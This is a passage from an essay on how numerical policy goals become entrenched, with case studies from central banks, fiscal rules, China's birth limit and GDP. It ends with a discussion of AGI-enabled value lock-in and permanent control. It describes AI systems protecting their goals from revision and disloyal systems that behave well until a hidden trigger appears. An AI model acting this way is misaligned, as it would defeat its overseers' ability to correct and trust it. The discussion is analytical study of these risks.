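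Governments may also be open to capture. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen follows, the committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the warnings, as users of national income figures had ignored Kuznets's, and became very keen to climb the ranking even though it brought no concrete reward. Prestige is a kind of reward, so the case doesn't prove that ministers had changed their values, but it does show that governments can put effort into improving a number when no money depends on it.

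People can use a proxy without value capture as long as they still decide whether it serves their goal. Someone who wants to be healthier can count her steps for three months, then stop if she feels no better. Nguyen contrasts this with people who keep describing their values in the old words but use the metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and still judge each of her articles by how often others cite it.

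This may be the most likely form of capture in a government, and it would be hard to detect. Ministers would still talk sincerely about welfare, but every report they commissioned would measure only whether output had risen. Reviewers would then approve the target at each scheduled review.

A simple public measure motivates people and lets strangers understand one another's reasons, and Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. He objects that people and groups learn which values suit them by living with those values and adjusting them, whereas a standard measure is useful largely because nobody adjusts it. It remains unclear how far value capture could go in a whole country. Citizens are probably harder to capture than law school applicants, because citizens experience their rents, journeys and illnesses directly, while applicants are making one choice about something they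 have never tried.

### When switching stops paying

Most of these mechanisms make a change of target more expensive as time passes. In a simple model with invented figures, a better target would be worth 2 units a year more than the present one, for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the gain from switching is

2 / 0.05 = 40 units

The loss from switching targets is zero at the start and grows by 3 units a year as institutions adapt to the old target. Switching is still barely worthwhile in year 13, when the loss is 39 units, but not in year 14, when it is 42, even though the alternative is still better than the old target by the same amount.

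A society that keeps the old target in year 14 is making the right decision, but it would have done much better to switch in year 1, when the net gain was 37 units. Elected politicians may lose interest in switching long before year 14. A minister who counts only the next four years sees a gain of about 7, which from year 3 onwards is smaller than the loss caused by switching.

The picture changes if the old target does more harm each year, as it might when officials keep pushing a proxy further from what it stood for. If the yearly loss grows by *g* units a year, the gain from switching in year *t* is

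(2 + *g* × *t*) / 0.05 + *g* / 0.05²

The first part is the value of permanently avoiding the current loss, and the second is the value of avoiding its future growth. The cost is still 3 × *t*.

| Growth in the yearly loss | Gain from switching in year *t* | Switching stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | from year 14 |
| 0.05 | 60 + *t* | from year 31 |
| 0.10 | 80 + 2*t* | from year 81 |
| 0.15 | 100 + 3*t* | never |

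In the bottom row the gain rises by 3 units a year, exactly as fast as the cost, so switching remains worthwhile indefinitely. Even slow growth in the yearly loss can have this effect, because each extra unit of loss continues for ever, while the society incurs the switching cost only once. But officials have to anticipate the growth. If the loss grows by 0.05 a year and they assume that it will stay at its present level, they will stop wanting to switch in year 21, ten years too early.

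Switching costs are unlikely to rise steadily forever. They may level off once institutions have adapted, and they can fall as contracts expire and officials retire. If the cost in the first example never rose above 39, switching would always be worthwhile. Governments can also lower the cost by making everyone change at once, as Britain's did when it moved to metric measurements. Pierson considers the British change a modest case because the main difficulty was coordination.

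A target can also survive because changing it would hurt one group, even if the country as a whole would lose little. If the Statistics Authority corrected the RPI tomorrow, bondholders would lose roughly what taxpayers gained. Such losses hardly belong in the model because they are offset by gains elsewhere, but a minister could still face furious opposition. A government that wants to replace a target may therefore do better to compensate the losers than to wait.

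### The argument from definition

The model compares both targets in units of value that belong to neither of them. A polity that defines value as its present measure has no such units, and this might entrench the measure without any help from contracts or lobbyists. Call the measure F. The argument runs:

1. "Good" means "raises expected F".
2. The polity adopts a proposal only if it judges the proposal good.
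3. Replacing F with another goal usually lowers expected F.
4. So the polity will usually judge replacing F to be bad, and refuse.

Suppose F is national income, and a reformer proposes pursuing life satisfaction instead. Officials reject the proposal because they forecast that it would leave income 8 per cent lower in 20 years. They needn't be corrupt or lazy to do this, since officials who apply the definition more conscientiously will defend it more reliably. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that artificial agents would tend to protect their goals for a similar reason, since an agent that switches to a new goal will usually do less to achieve the old one.

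The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can be false. Replacing F does usually lower it, because people tend to produce less of something once they stop trying to. But sometimes they pursue F so clumsily that they would produce more of it by pursuing another goal. A school judged by reading tests might get better results if its teachers aimed at making children enjoy books. Keeping the goal open to revision can also raise F, for example if F is life satisfaction and citizens are happier when they can change what their government pursues. Hanson suggests that a legislature could build its own later revisions into the formula, but legislators might then redefine welfare as something easy to raise.

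A polity that governs by F doesn't have to judge every proposal by F, because a parliament can tell its ministries to judge roads and hospitals by F while it judges F itself on other grounds. The Statistics Authority did something similar when it calculated the RPI every month and urged everybody to stop using it. But the body that judges F has to remain able to think in other terms. Its formal independence won't help much if its members rose through the ministries by raising F, read only reports about F and have come to care about F for its own sake.

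The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that for any proposed definition of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether the thing it names is good. If "good" meant "raises national income", then asking "Income rose, but was that good?" would be as pointless as asking "Income rose, but did income rise?" The first question plainly has a point, so "good" and "raises national income" don't mean the same thing.

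Many philosophers think that Moore's argument proves less than he believed. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. A follower of Bentham can likewise say that goodness turns out to be happiness, although the two words differ in meaning. But someone who says this is claiming to have discovered something and must give reasons, which others can dispute, so the claim can't rescue the argument from definition, which requires that there be nothing to dispute.

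A law can still stipulate that "improvement" in official documents means a rise in F, and Moore's argument doesn't refute a stipulation. But citizens can ask their question in other words, such as whether the rise was worth what they gave up for it. The definition blocks revision only if the officials who hear that question have no power to act on it, or if people have adopted F as their own goal so completely that they no longer ask.

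## Numerical goals that were revised and some that were not

In six well-known cases, the numerical goals that were hardest to amend did not consistently last longest, which suggests that legal barriers are not the main thing keeping such goals in place. The cases range from a central bank's goal in a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change, to GDP growth, which governments pursue although hardly any law requires it. Two of the six, Germany's limit on borrowing and Brazil's cap on public spending, are constraints. Neither country treated a small deficit as the purpose of government, so these two cases are evidence only about entrenchment.

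### Two central banks

New Zealand's inflation target began with an unplanned remark on television. By 1988 inflation had fallen far from its 1985 peak in the high teens, but the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried that people now expected it to settle at 5 to 7 per cent. On 1 April, without consulting his officials, he told an interviewer that policy would bring it down to "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent". This account comes from Sherwin (1999), a deputy governor of the country's Reserve Bank, in *Mr Sherwin discusses the origins of New Zealand’s inflation targeting regime*. In Reuters' *The mouse that roared* (2023), Douglas recalled that he "just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck". According to Quartz, however, officials had to turn his remark into a target. They estimated that price statistics overstated inflation by about 0.75 percentage points, rounded this up to 1,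 and arrived at a ceiling of 2 per cent.

An Act of 1989 made price stability the bank's only economic objective, in place of a list that had included production, trade and full employment. Parliament passed it without a dissenting vote, although 10 of the 23 submissions to the committee had questioned the single goal. The finance minister and the bank's governor set the numerical target in a separate agreement, which they had to renegotiate whenever the government appointed or reappointed a governor. The governor could lose the job for missing the target.

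New Zealand's inflation target changed fairly often. McDermott and Williams (2018), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, count 13 agreements since 1990. The first set a band of 0 to 2 per cent. A new coalition widened it to 0 to 3 in 1996, and the central bank didn't object, because it had learned that holding inflation in a narrow band made the rest of the economy less stable. In 2002, after complaints that tight policy was holding back growth, the band became 1 to 3, and since 2012 the bank has had to focus on the midpoint of 2. The bank's researchers found one drawback, which was that people's long-run expectations of inflation rose immediately after the 2002 change.

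The objective itself remained the only one until a Labour-led government added a second, supporting maximum sustainable employment, in a December 2018 law that took effect the next April. Five years later a government led by the National Party removed the second objective. In a statement published by Scoop as *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation*, the finance minister called the addition a mistake that had raised the risk of errors, because the law didn't rank the two goals. The removal was the new government's first piece of legislation, and Parliament passed it under urgency within two days. Opposition parties called it pointless, according to RNZ's *Reserve Bank dual mandate repeal passes through Parliament* (2023).

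The government's advisers came close to agreeing with the opposition. New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) notes that the employment goal had made no material difference to the bank's decisions, because the two goals usually called for the same interest rates. The Treasury preferred to leave the Act alone and change only the minister's instructions to the bank, partly because one amendment might make the next one easier. It saw an advantage in emphasising prices, which are easier to measure than full employment. One of the governing parties, New Zealand First, voted for the employment goal in 2018 and voted to remove it in 2023, according to interest.co.nz. The original objective had lasted 29 years, although a bare majority could have changed it at any time. After the parties stopped agreeing about it, they changed it twice in five years.

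The European Central Bank has a similar objective with far stronger protection. The Maastricht Treaty, in force since 1993, makes price stability the bank's primary objective and lets it support other aims only where they don't conflict with that one. All 27 member states would have to ratify any change. But the treaty doesn't define price stability, and the bank's governing council has set and revised the definition without a vote in any parliament. In 1998 the council defined it as inflation below 2 per cent. In 2003 it said it would aim for "below, but close to, 2%". In 2021, after inflation had been too low for most of a decade, it adopted a target of exactly 2 per cent and declared overshooting and undershooting equally undesirable.

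The two banks face very different legal barriers, yet both objectives lasted for decades and both numbers were revised to 2 per cent. Other countries' choices probably matter more than the law in explaining this. Sherwin listed seven countries that had adopted formal targets between 1988 and 1994, and all seven targets were centred within half a percentage point of 2 per cent. A central bank that now preferred 4 per cent would have to explain to lenders why it was the exception. That pressure has little to do with whether 2 per cent is the right target. New Zealand's officials had arrived at the number by rounding.

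### Two constitutional limits

In December 2016 Brazil's Congress amended the constitution to freeze most federal spending in real terms for 20 years. The government chose the level by taking what it was already spending and letting it rise only with inflation. Under such a rule the state shrinks relative to the economy. If spending starts at 20 per cent of GDP and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, it falls to about 13.5 per cent after 20 years:

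20 / 1.02²⁰ ≈ 13.5

The finance ministry and many investors defended the cap as proof that the country would control its debts. Changing it required a three-fifths majority in two rounds of voting in each house. Congress did so several times in the following years, to exempt emergency spending in the pandemic, to change how it calculated the cap, and to pay for larger benefits in the election year of 2022. President Bolsonaro's government sought some of these changes, though it said it supported the cap. In December 2022, after Lula da Silva won the presidency, another amendment raised the limit for 2023 and provided for the cap to lapse once a replacement became law. The replacement, enacted in August 2023, lets spending grow by 70 per cent of the growth in revenue, within a range of 0.6 to 2.5 per cent a year after inflation. An absolute majority of both houses can amend this rule.

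The limit was meant to last 20 years but lasted less than seven. Putting a number in the country's constitution doesn't protect it much, even though an amendment needs a three-fifths majority, because the constitution is amended more than three times a year on average. The amendment that retired the cap was the 126th since 1988, when the constitution was adopted.

Germany's debt brake lasted longer. In 2009 the two largest parties wrote into the constitution that, after adjusting for the business cycle, the federal government could borrow no more than 0.35 per cent of GDP a year and the states could not borrow at all. The parties settled on the figure by bargaining. Amending the rule takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. In November 2023 the constitutional court enforced the rule by striking down a transfer of €60 billion in unused emergency borrowing, and a year later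 the governing coalition collapsed in a dispute about the budget.

The wish to spend much more on defence finally led Germany to loosen the debt brake. After the election of February 2025, the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens together held 413 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, seven short of the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. They therefore passed the amendment in March in the outgoing Bundestag, where they still had enough votes. *Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Dullien 2026) lists the main changes. The government may borrow without limit for defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP, the states may borrow 0.35 per cent of GDP, and a separate fund can borrow €500 billion for infrastructure and climate protection over 12 years.

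The new government then set up an expert commission to propose a permanent reform. Solveen (2025), in *Will the German debt brake be further loosened?*, expected it to create little extra room for federal borrowing. By the spring the members agreed that the defence exemption should end eventually, but disagreed about when. Those appointed by the Christian Democrats wanted defence back under the brake from 2030, while those appointed by the Social Democrats thought this too abrupt and wanted to exempt public investment as well (osna.fm, *German Debt‑Brake Reform Stalls as SPD and CDU Clash Over Defense Cuts*). In July n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that the finance minister would receive three proposals instead of one. The commission's report was still not available in August, according to the Bundesbank's *Public finances*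 (2026).

Feld (2026) defends a strict debt brake in *Für eine Schuldenbremse mit Biss* as a safeguard for sound public finances, European stability and fairness to future generations. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, accepts that some extra borrowing for defence and infrastructure is reasonable. But it finds that the government also uses loans exempt from the brake to fill ordinary budget gaps, and warns that current plans could eventually push public debt above 100 per cent of GDP, from 63.5 per cent in 2025.

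Legal entrenchment favours whatever text is in force. The two-thirds rule now protects the looser debt brake, which three parties wrote within weeks of an election. A majority that wanted to restore the old limit or exempt investment would face the same barrier that reformers faced before 2025.

### China's limit on births

In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee published an open letter asking its members to have only one child, in order to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh attributed a large role in the policy's origin to Song Jian, an expert on missile guidance. Song's team used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state, to project the population a century ahead. If women went on having three children each, every generation would be over 40 per cent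 larger than the one before, and China would have more than four billion people by 2080.

The missile scientists' arithmetic was sound, but they assumed that China's fertility would stay at three births per woman for a hundred years, when it had just fallen from nearly six to fewer than three within a decade. Social scientists had alternatives, such as a proposal by Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial party school, to let couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births widely. But the social scientists had less data and less prestige than the missile scientists, whose projections looked more like hard science.

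The party's leaders could change the one-child limit by their own decision. The constitution of 1982 required couples to practise family planning but did not say how many children they could have, and China had no national law on the subject until 2001. In 1984 the leaders began to relax the limit for many rural couples whose first child was a girl, and by the late 1990s a little over 60 per cent of couples lived under a strict one-child rule. The letter of 1980 had said that a different policy would be possible after about 30 years, and the strict rule lasted until the end of 2015.

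The policy's harms were widely known. In 1983 alone, health workers carried out more than 20 million sterilisations, many of them under compulsion. By the mid-2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, largely because parents allowed only one child aborted girls. In 2004 demographers began petitioning the leadership to relax the rule. They argued that fertility was already too low to sustain the population, that the country was ageing quickly, and that most of the fall in births had happened before 1980 or would have happened anyway as people grew richer. They could also point to Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province that had tried Liang's two-child scheme since 1985. Its population grew more slowly than the country's between the censuses of 1982 and 2000.

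The main defender of the limit was the family planning commission, which had about half a million full-time staff. Local governments also depended on the fines. 24 provinces collected around 20 billion yuan from parents with unauthorised children in 2012. A two-child limit would have reduced both the officials' work and the local governments' income from fines.

False reporting helped the commission too. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang found that mayors gained promotion by reporting good enforcement. Officials therefore had a strong reason to leave births out of their reports. The 2000 census implied about 1.2 births per woman, against the roughly 2.1 that keep a population stable. The commission replied that families and officials were hiding children, and put the true figure at about 1.8. Because the enforcement system had corrupted the data, nobody could easily prove that the system had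 already reached its goal. But even 1.8 was below 2.1, so the commission also had to argue that births would surge if the limit were lifted. As late as 2014, the demographer Zhai Zhenwu and two colleagues forecast a peak of almost 50 million births a year if all couples were immediately allowed a second child.

In March 2013, a few months after Xi Jinping took over the party, the government merged China's family planning commission into the health ministry. In November it relaxed the one-child rule for couples in which either partner was an only child. Since the merger came first, the commission's loss of independence may have made the change easier, but the leadership may equally have merged the commission because it had already decided to change course. The labour force had begun to shrink, which strengthened the case for reform.

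China allowed all couples to have two children from January 2016. About 18 million babies were born that year, but births fell to under 10 million by 2022. In 2021 the government raised the limit to three and abolished the fines. It now wants more births, but relaxing the limit has not produced them. Since 2025 the government has also paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, and in January 2026 it ended a tax exemption for contraceptives that had lasted about three decades.

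### GDP and its proposed replacements

GDP growth has had less legal protection than any of these numbers. Since the OECD's ministers set their target in 1961, critics have proposed many alternatives, including the Human Development Index of 1990 and the measures that a French commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz recommended in 2009.

The most official attempt so far is under way at the United Nations. In 2024 its member states agreed by consensus to address the over-reliance on GDP (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, *Interim Progress Report*, 2025). The Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025, and a year later it published its recommendations in *Counting What Counts* (2026). Governments had asked the group only to complement GDP, and it proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, according to Asianet Newsable. The UN trade body UNCTAD,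 which helps run the group's secretariat, also promotes its own Inclusive Growth Index. At the end of June 2026 diplomats were holding informal talks about the scope of the negotiations to follow, according to the United Nations.

A dashboard can provide useful evidence, but it can't serve as a single goal the way GDP can. Without weights, it ranks one policy above another only if the policy is at least as good on every indicator. If each of the 31 indicators were an independent coin toss, the chance that either of two policies would win on all of them would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so the true chance is higher, but most serious choices would still involve a conflict between indicators. A weighted index would resolve these conflicts, but governments would have to agree on the weights, including how much schooling makes up for a lost forest.

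National wellbeing frameworks have the same limitation. Wales went furthest in law with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to work towards seven goals. The Welsh government tracks these goals with 50 indicators. Australia published a framework in 2023, with 50 indicators under five themes. Both frameworks give officials a reason to consider more than output and may well improve decisions, but neither includes a rule for what to do when the indicators disagree, and ministers in both countries continue to promise growth.

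Many fiscal rules also depend on GDP. Germany's debt brake limits borrowing to a share of GDP and exempts defence spending above another share. The European Union judges national deficits against 3 per cent of GDP. If statisticians stopped calculating GDP, these rules would have to be rewritten. This explains why the statistic survives more than why governments pursue growth, since a government could keep calculating GDP without caring whether it rose. Governments pursue growth partly because it raises tax revenue and makes promises to pensioners easier to keep. So the persistence of the goal isn't by itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

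Statisticians have revised GDP without much public argument. The international manual that defines it has been through several editions since 1953, and the one adopted in 2025 gives more attention to net measures of output, which subtract the depletion of natural resources. A standing committee of experts proposes a single text and countries generally accept it, but nobody has a comparable role in deciding what governments should pursue.

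### Law, dependent interests or no agreed replacement

| Number | Where it was written | How it was chosen | What a change required | How long it lasted | Main defenders | What brought revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand: price stability alone | Objective in an Act, number in an agreement | A minister's remark, then officials' rough estimate | A majority in Parliament; minister and governor for the number | Objective 29 years, first band 6 | Reserve Bank, main parties | Changes of government |
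| European Central Bank: price stability | Objective in a treaty, number in the bank's strategy | The bank's governing council | Ratification by all members; a council decision for the number | Objective unchanged since 1993, number restated in 2003 and 2021 | The bank | For the number, years of low inflation |
| Brazil: spending cap | Constitution | Existing spending, frozen in real terms | Three fifths of both houses, twice | Under 7 of 20 years | Finance ministry, investors | Pandemic, election promises |
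| Germany: debt brake | Constitution | Bargaining between parties | Two thirds of both chambers | Almost 16 years, then loosened | Christian Democrats, many economists | Defence spending |
| China: one child | Party policy, later national and provincial law | Projections by a missile scientist's team | A decision by party leaders | 35 years | Family planning commission | Ageing, new leadership |
| GDP growth | Mostly in plans and promises | Wartime accounts, then collective targets | Nothing formal | Over 60 years | Finance ministries, firms, many voters | No replacement so far |

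These cases are famous partly because the goals lasted a long time or ended dramatically. Governments have announced many other numerical goals that are now forgotten. The money supply targets of the 1970s, for example, mostly disappeared within about ten years. A random sample of goals would probably show much less persistence than the table does. It might also make legal protection look more effective, because politicians tend to entrench the numbers they expect their successors to attack. Brazil's cap may have ended quickly because it was contested from the start, and it might have ended sooner without constitutional protection.

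The law doesn't explain well how long a numerical goal lasts. Two of the three longest-lived goals, China's limit and GDP growth, had almost no formal protection. The law had more effect on how goals were revised. The European Central Bank reinterpreted a phrase it couldn't amend, Brazil's Congress made exceptions, and Germany's parties used the outgoing parliament after voters had elected a new one. In each case, people who wanted a different number found the easiest legal way to get it. This took time, and in Germany it also took the fall of a government, so the delay could matter a great deal to anyone who needed the money in 2023.

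Interests that depended on the goal explain China's case best. A workable alternative existed in 1980, a county had tested it from 1985, and no law prevented a change, but a large organisation's jobs and reputation depended on the limit. That organisation won the argument much more easily because political leaders allowed little open criticism. Such interests explain the central banks' case less well. Many borrowers would have gained from higher inflation, and in New Zealand they needed only a parliamentary majority to get it.

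The lack of an agreed replacement fits the most cases. This explanation needs independent evidence, because one can always infer from a number's survival that people hadn't agreed on another. Several cases provide some. Germany's government asked a commission for one reform and was due to receive three proposals. The United Nations' members agreed unanimously that they relied too much on GDP, then asked for indicators to use alongside it. Brazil's Congress wouldn't let the spending cap lapse until a new rule was ready. In New Zealand, where the main parties had long agreed on price stability, the goal became easy to change as soon as one of them had a different goal to offer. On this evidence, the lack of an agreed replacement is the best single explanation, though China shows that having one ready may not be enough.

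## Whether a society's goal could be fixed permanently

China's limit on births ended after the Communist Party's leaders changed their minds, and the single goal of New Zealand's central bank ended after a party with a different goal won office. In both cases somebody with power came to prefer something else, so a goal could become permanent if nobody with power ever came to prefer an alternative.

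*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses the term "value lock-in" for cases where an event greatly narrows the range of values that powerful actors are likely to hold from then on. More than one goal can survive such an event. Suppose governments might now end up pursuing growth, happiness, piety or conquest, and some event left only growth and happiness as serious possibilities for the next million years. Values would have locked in, even though people could still argue about which of the two to pursue.

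The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used "lock-in" to mean that key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues instead define it by what powerful actors are likely to do, because it is hard to say whether an AI system can do something its makers designed it to dislike. They admit that their definition fails to distinguish a ruler who rashly freezes his first idea of a good society from a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

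William MacAskill thinks this is the best available definition of "lock-in", but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas he worries mainly about rulers who could change society but never choose to. It also suggests that society stands still. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, the distant future might be better or worse as a result, even if the American system of government changed many times. MacAskill therefore looks for events that could easily have gone differently, that have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. By that standard, a growth target could matter permanently even if every country later dropped it, for instance if it had helped determine which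 country was strongest when AGI arrived.

### What has ended regimes so far

Foreign armies have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

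Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be true if most dictators lose office for reasons other than aging, while the few regimes that survive for decades change mainly when a leader dies.

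Some rebels have won because the army joined them or stood aside, and others have won even though it opposed them. New technology has changed values more slowly. Farming brought people into large settlements, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that none of these causes has to operate in future. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems don't age, and automated soldiers who shared the government's goal wouldn't desert it. Technology would stop disrupting society once people had invented everything important. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but eventually comes to rest. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but for a goal to become permanent, all of these causes would have to stop, and none of them has stopped so far.

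### Three steps to a permanent goal

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a goal for millions of years, but they say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

The argument starts with how to store the goal. Writing preserves too little. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about later inventions. A future polity could instead store a whole mind, such as a detailed computer emulation of a founder's brain or an AGI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Whenever officials were unsure what the goal required, they could start up the stored mind and ask it.

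Computers can also copy such a mind almost perfectly. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of an error in a particular binary digit, the chance that a majority of three copies have that error after a year is about 1 in 3,400. With 21 copies, repaired every year to match the majority, the chance of losing that digit within a million years is about 1 in 30 billion. These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the polity would have to keep them far apart.

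The next step is to get an institution to pursue the stored goal. Human officials always have other desires, such as status or an easy life. AGI could do all of their jobs if somebody solves the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems that try to do what their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a relatively easy version would be enough. The systems would need only human-level ability. They could be slow and expensive to make, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. They could also differ a little from their makers, who might still trust them more than a long line of human descendants.

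MacAskill describes how a dominant country might use a constitution to fix its goal permanently. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, build police and military systems that obeyed the AGI, and keep copies of it in several places. It would sometimes reload the original AGI to check that newer versions still had the same goal, much as Americans could check their reading of the US Constitution if they could still ask James Madison what he meant.

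The last step is for the institution to survive. Even a small risk from natural disasters adds up over such periods. Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would leave humanity a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because volcanoes and asteroids threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, whereas machines could run on nuclear power.

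Human opponents would face an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. On one rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That is $88,000 a year for each person watched, more than any government could have paid to watch everyone. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a tenfold fall each decade would bring the yearly cost per person below $100 after 30 years. The institution might also need to do much less, such as only stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space.

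Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps about storage and survival solid but are less sure about faithful pursuit of the goal. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up all growth and invention. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

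### Checks against drift

An institution that acts in a changing world has to keep learning, and learning might alter its values. Humans don't seem to store their values separately from the rest of their thinking, and AGI might not either. Perfect copying wouldn't prevent this, because the change would come from a system that was working correctly and had reached a new conclusion.

Suppose the goal is to preserve democracy, and officials must decide whether each of a person's digital copies may vote. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several fresh copies of the original judge, none of which has had time to drift. Each copy would learn the facts in a different order, and then they would discuss the case. If the verdicts depended on the order, the institution would know that something other than the goal was affecting the verdicts.

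For routine work, the institution could frequently reset each system to a well-tested state. Where a job required long experience, a less experienced copy of the system could watch it for dangerous actions. Testers could simulate a coup to see which side a system took, and they could inspect its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Several systems could also do the same task and vote on the result.

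Voting removes only random drift, so it can't correct an error if one argument persuades every copy. The institution could keep its systems away from that argument, or ban philosophy altogether. An incoherent goal might then last indefinitely because nobody was allowed to examine it. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that all institutions willing to reflect might eventually reach similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could preserve very different values.

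Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives a signal testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest placing a system under supervision whenever such an unusual signal appears, or detecting its plan beforehand by reading its internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate whatever internal drift it wanted to, but they can't show that they have identified every source of drift.

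### Why a simple number would lose its advantage

A society that wants its goal to outlast its founders has so far had a good reason to choose a number, because a simple measure is easier to pass on than a phrase such as "a good life", which each generation can reinterpret. A statistician can calculate national income from a manual without ever having met Simon Kuznets, who helped develop the measure. However, a simple measure may leave out most of what people value.

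Crude measures such as GDP are easier to fix permanently than subtle goals, but AGI would remove most of this advantage. Bhutan's government reduced happiness to 33 indicators, each with a threshold. With AGI, it could instead store a mind that retained everything its people could explain about happiness, including the exceptions. A society could then fix a subtle goal as firmly as a crude one, so it would not have to accept GDP merely because it was durable.

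Even a numerical goal would need interpretation over a million years. Kuznets and Gilbert couldn't agree on how national output should treat government spending, although they were describing the same economy in the same decade. A polity that pursued GDP for a million years might have to decide whether a digital mind is a consumer or a piece of equipment. The GDP manual wouldn't cover this, so the polity would still need something like the stored judge to decide.

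Numerical goals would keep some of their appeal, because rival groups can sometimes agree on a formula when they can't agree on a philosophy, and outsiders can check whether a government is following it. Preserving a goal in more detail also doesn't make it a better goal, since a stored mind would retain its founders' prejudices as accurately as their wisdom.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

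MacAskill describes several ways values could last without an institution built to preserve them. One is that the people who hold them stay alive. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine might have a similar effect by ending ageing, although a biological ruler could still change his mind.

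Rulers could also design their successors. Children now grow up with views that their parents didn't choose, which is one way moral opinion changes. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose the systems' goals. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who were designed to support him. Moral opinion could also stop changing without a dictator, if ordinary people each made sure that the next generation shared current morals.

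People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and others might make themselves permanently loathe some opinion because their neighbours expected it. This would matter for the long term mainly if these people also kept power for a very long time.

Some of these routes don't require one power to rule the world. Two countries could have AGI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's military systems would obey it. If defending a star system turned out to be much easier than attacking one, whoever settled a system first might keep it indefinitely.

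A government might start with temporary control and extend it. In MacAskill's example, leaders who can secure power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If such a government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each term, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 terms, or more than 10 million years. If the risk halved with each term, its chance of never losing power would be about 81 per cent. The difficulty is doubling the length of each term without raising the risk. Leaders have often hoped to do this, but none has managed it for more than a few terms.

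MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. If the future were now equally likely to be excellent or worthless, with no other possibilities, a fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer could typically put the chance of an excellent future at about 79 per cent or about 21 per cent. MacAskill expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

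He doesn't derive the figure from a model, so it is best read as one philosopher's judgement. It depends heavily on AGI arriving soon. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition.

Finnveden and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If a society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, the chance that it does so is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and over 99 per cent within 5,000. The argument works only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink. A society that became steadily better at avoiding such states might never enter one, though Finnveden and colleagues would say that at least one thing about it had become stable.

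### Depending on systems that pursue what is easy to measure

A society might also lose control of its goal without anyone planning to fix one permanently. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argued that machine learning would make measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't use the same method to learn to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether it succeeded. Likewise, a system could learn to raise reported life satisfaction without helping people live good lives.

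Companies and governments would adopt these systems because they worked, and hand them more and more decisions. Christiano expected human reasoning to lose influence over the future as this happened. The result would resemble the damage that Goodhart's law describes, except that the people who noticed it might no longer be able to change the target.

It isn't obvious why they couldn't. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, proposed five mechanisms that might stop them:

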